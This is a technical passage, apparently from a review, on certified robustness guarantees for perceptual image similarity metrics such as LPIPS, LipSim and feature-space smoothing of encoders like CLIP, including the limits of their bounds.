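One rule takes the median score over noisy copies of the image. If the noise has strength σ and the perturbation has length ε, the median after the attack must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the scores before it, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies this rule to models that rate an image without an original. The rule also works for LPIPS if the reference stays fixed, and it does not require the triangle inequality. However, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova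 (2025) point out in *FS-IQA* that the noise hides fine textures and compression artefacts, which a quality metric is supposed to measure.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) handles outputs more complex than a number, such as images or feature vectors. It finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its centre. Suppose a ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any perturbation of length up to ε. The smallest ball after the perturbation then has a radius of at most R and contains at least half of the outputs, so the two balls share a point. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most 2R apart.

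Finding the smallest ball is too slow in general, so Kumar and Goldstein return the noisy output with the lowest median distance to the others. This raises the limit to 3R. Each step assumes the worst case, in which the centres and the shared point lie on a straight line.

The limit is looser still for LPIPS because its squared form breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance between neighbours is 1 and between the outer two it is 4, twice the sum of the two steps. Allowing for this factor of 2 each time the inequality is applied raises the limit from 3R to 10R. With R = 0.05, this guarantees only that the LPIPS distance stays below 0.5.

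Ghazanfari and colleagues call this bound excessively loose. The unsquared distance would satisfy the triangle inequality and restore the factor of 3, but tripling an unsquared distance multiplies its square by 9. Nearly all of the apparent loss therefore comes from squaring the distance.

Kumar and Goldstein studied BigGAN, a network that generates an image from 128 numbers, and bounded how much the image could change, as measured by LPIPS, when an attacker altered the numbers slightly. They did not certify LPIPS itself against altered photographs. They tested 50 random inputs, each of which took about three minutes of computation. Because the bound is in units of LPIPS, two generated images could satisfy it and still look different if LPIPS misses the difference.

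### Certified features since 2025

Shumitskaya and colleagues add noise to a metric's features instead of the image, and apply this to LPIPS, DISTS, DreamSim and three metrics that need no reference image. They keep each metric's network fixed, train a small module that reduces its output to 512 features, and take the median score over 2,000 noisy versions of those features. The image therefore passes through the large network only once. They report correlations with human ratings up to 30.9% higher than those of earlier certified defences.

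The noise certifies the score against changes to the features, so the method still has to convert a limit on features into a limit on pixels. It divides the feature noise σ_f by the largest stretch of the Jacobian J at the original image:

$$\varepsilon_x=\frac{\sigma_f}{\|J(x)\|_2}$$

This formula assumes that the network stays linear near the image. Suppose σ_f is 0.1 and the network stretches differences by a factor of 2 at the image. The formula then gives a radius of 0.05. If the stretch jumped to 20 at a distance of 0.01, a perturbation of 0.014 could move the features by 0.1. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the features of trained encoders move further than the Jacobian predicts for medium-sized steps. The radius in *FS-IQA* is therefore an estimate, although the paper presents it as a guarantee.

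Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, give a bound that doesn't depend on linearity. They average an encoder's length-1 feature vectors over noisy copies of the image. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy copies' features and the original's, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After any perturbation of length ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features and the original ones is at least

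$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

With c = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the similarity cannot fall below 0.75.

Ordinary encoders respond too strongly to noise for this method to certify much. With σ = 0.5, CLIP's similarity was certified to stay above 0.5 within an average radius of only 0.10. Xia and colleagues raised this radius to 0.46 by placing a denoising network before the encoder and a small correcting network after it. For SigLIP 2, another encoder that matches images with text, the radius rose from 0.13 to 0.51. They trained the added networks on 50 ImageNet classes and tested on other images from the same classes, so the radii may be smaller on other kinds of images. Each estimate also needs 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

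A cosine similarity of 0.5 is a lenient threshold because it lets the features turn by 60 degrees. For retrieval, Xia and colleagues calculate how far the features can turn before the top result changes. Their formula uses the same geometry as LipSim's and gives a critical similarity of √(1 − R²). In the worked example, this similarity is 0.45, and a smoothed encoder with c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 would certify the choice against perturbations up to a length of about 0.53. Xia and colleagues applied the formula to captions, not to a choice between two images.

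Other recent work certifies whether two images match, rather than the distance between them. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a hash for which software can verify limits on an attacker's success. According to RWTH Aachen, where one of them works, the training covers both evasion, where a copy escapes a match, and collision, where an unrelated image produces one. Sun and colleagues' certificate covers only evasion. None of these newer papers appears to report a certified 2AFC score on NIGHTS, so LipSim's scores remain the main figures for agreement with people.

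### Missed changes and the pixel norm

The 1-Lipschitz condition limits how far features can move when an image changes, but does not require them to move at all. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would satisfy the condition and rate all images identical. LipSim's certificate therefore limits false alarms from small perturbations, but it does not show that two images with a small distance look alike.

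LipSim's certificate does limit how much an attacker can hide an existing difference. If LipSim gives two different images a distance of 0.7, an attacker who alters one of them by an ℓ2 length of 0.5 cannot bring the distance below 0.2. But the attacker could search for a third image, far away in pixel values, that looks different from the original and scores close to it. Kettunen and colleagues ran this kind of search on LPIPS, and no certificate described here rules it out.

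A matching guarantee against missing visible changes would need a minimum on how far the features move. That minimum would have to apply only to changes people can see, and no formula identifies those reliably. Pixel distance would not work, because an encoder with fewer features than pixel values must be insensitive to most directions of pixel change, and because people don't notice some large pixel changes either.

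The same difficulty affects existing certificates. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel might change its values by a root mean square of ten levels. On a 224 by 224 image, this is an ℓ2 distance of about 15, far beyond LipSim's ceiling. The proof therefore does not cover this nearly invisible shift, even though tolerating such changes was a main reason for replacing pixel distances with learned metrics.

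The guarantee can still help when a metric limits the changes an attacker can make. Any change of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 has a LipSim distance of at most 0.125, so a threat model that allows LipSim distances up to 0.125 includes every such change. A classifier's true robust accuracy under this threat model would be a lower bound on its accuracy under those small pixel changes. The bound could be unnecessarily low, because the threat model could also admit images that look nothing like the original.
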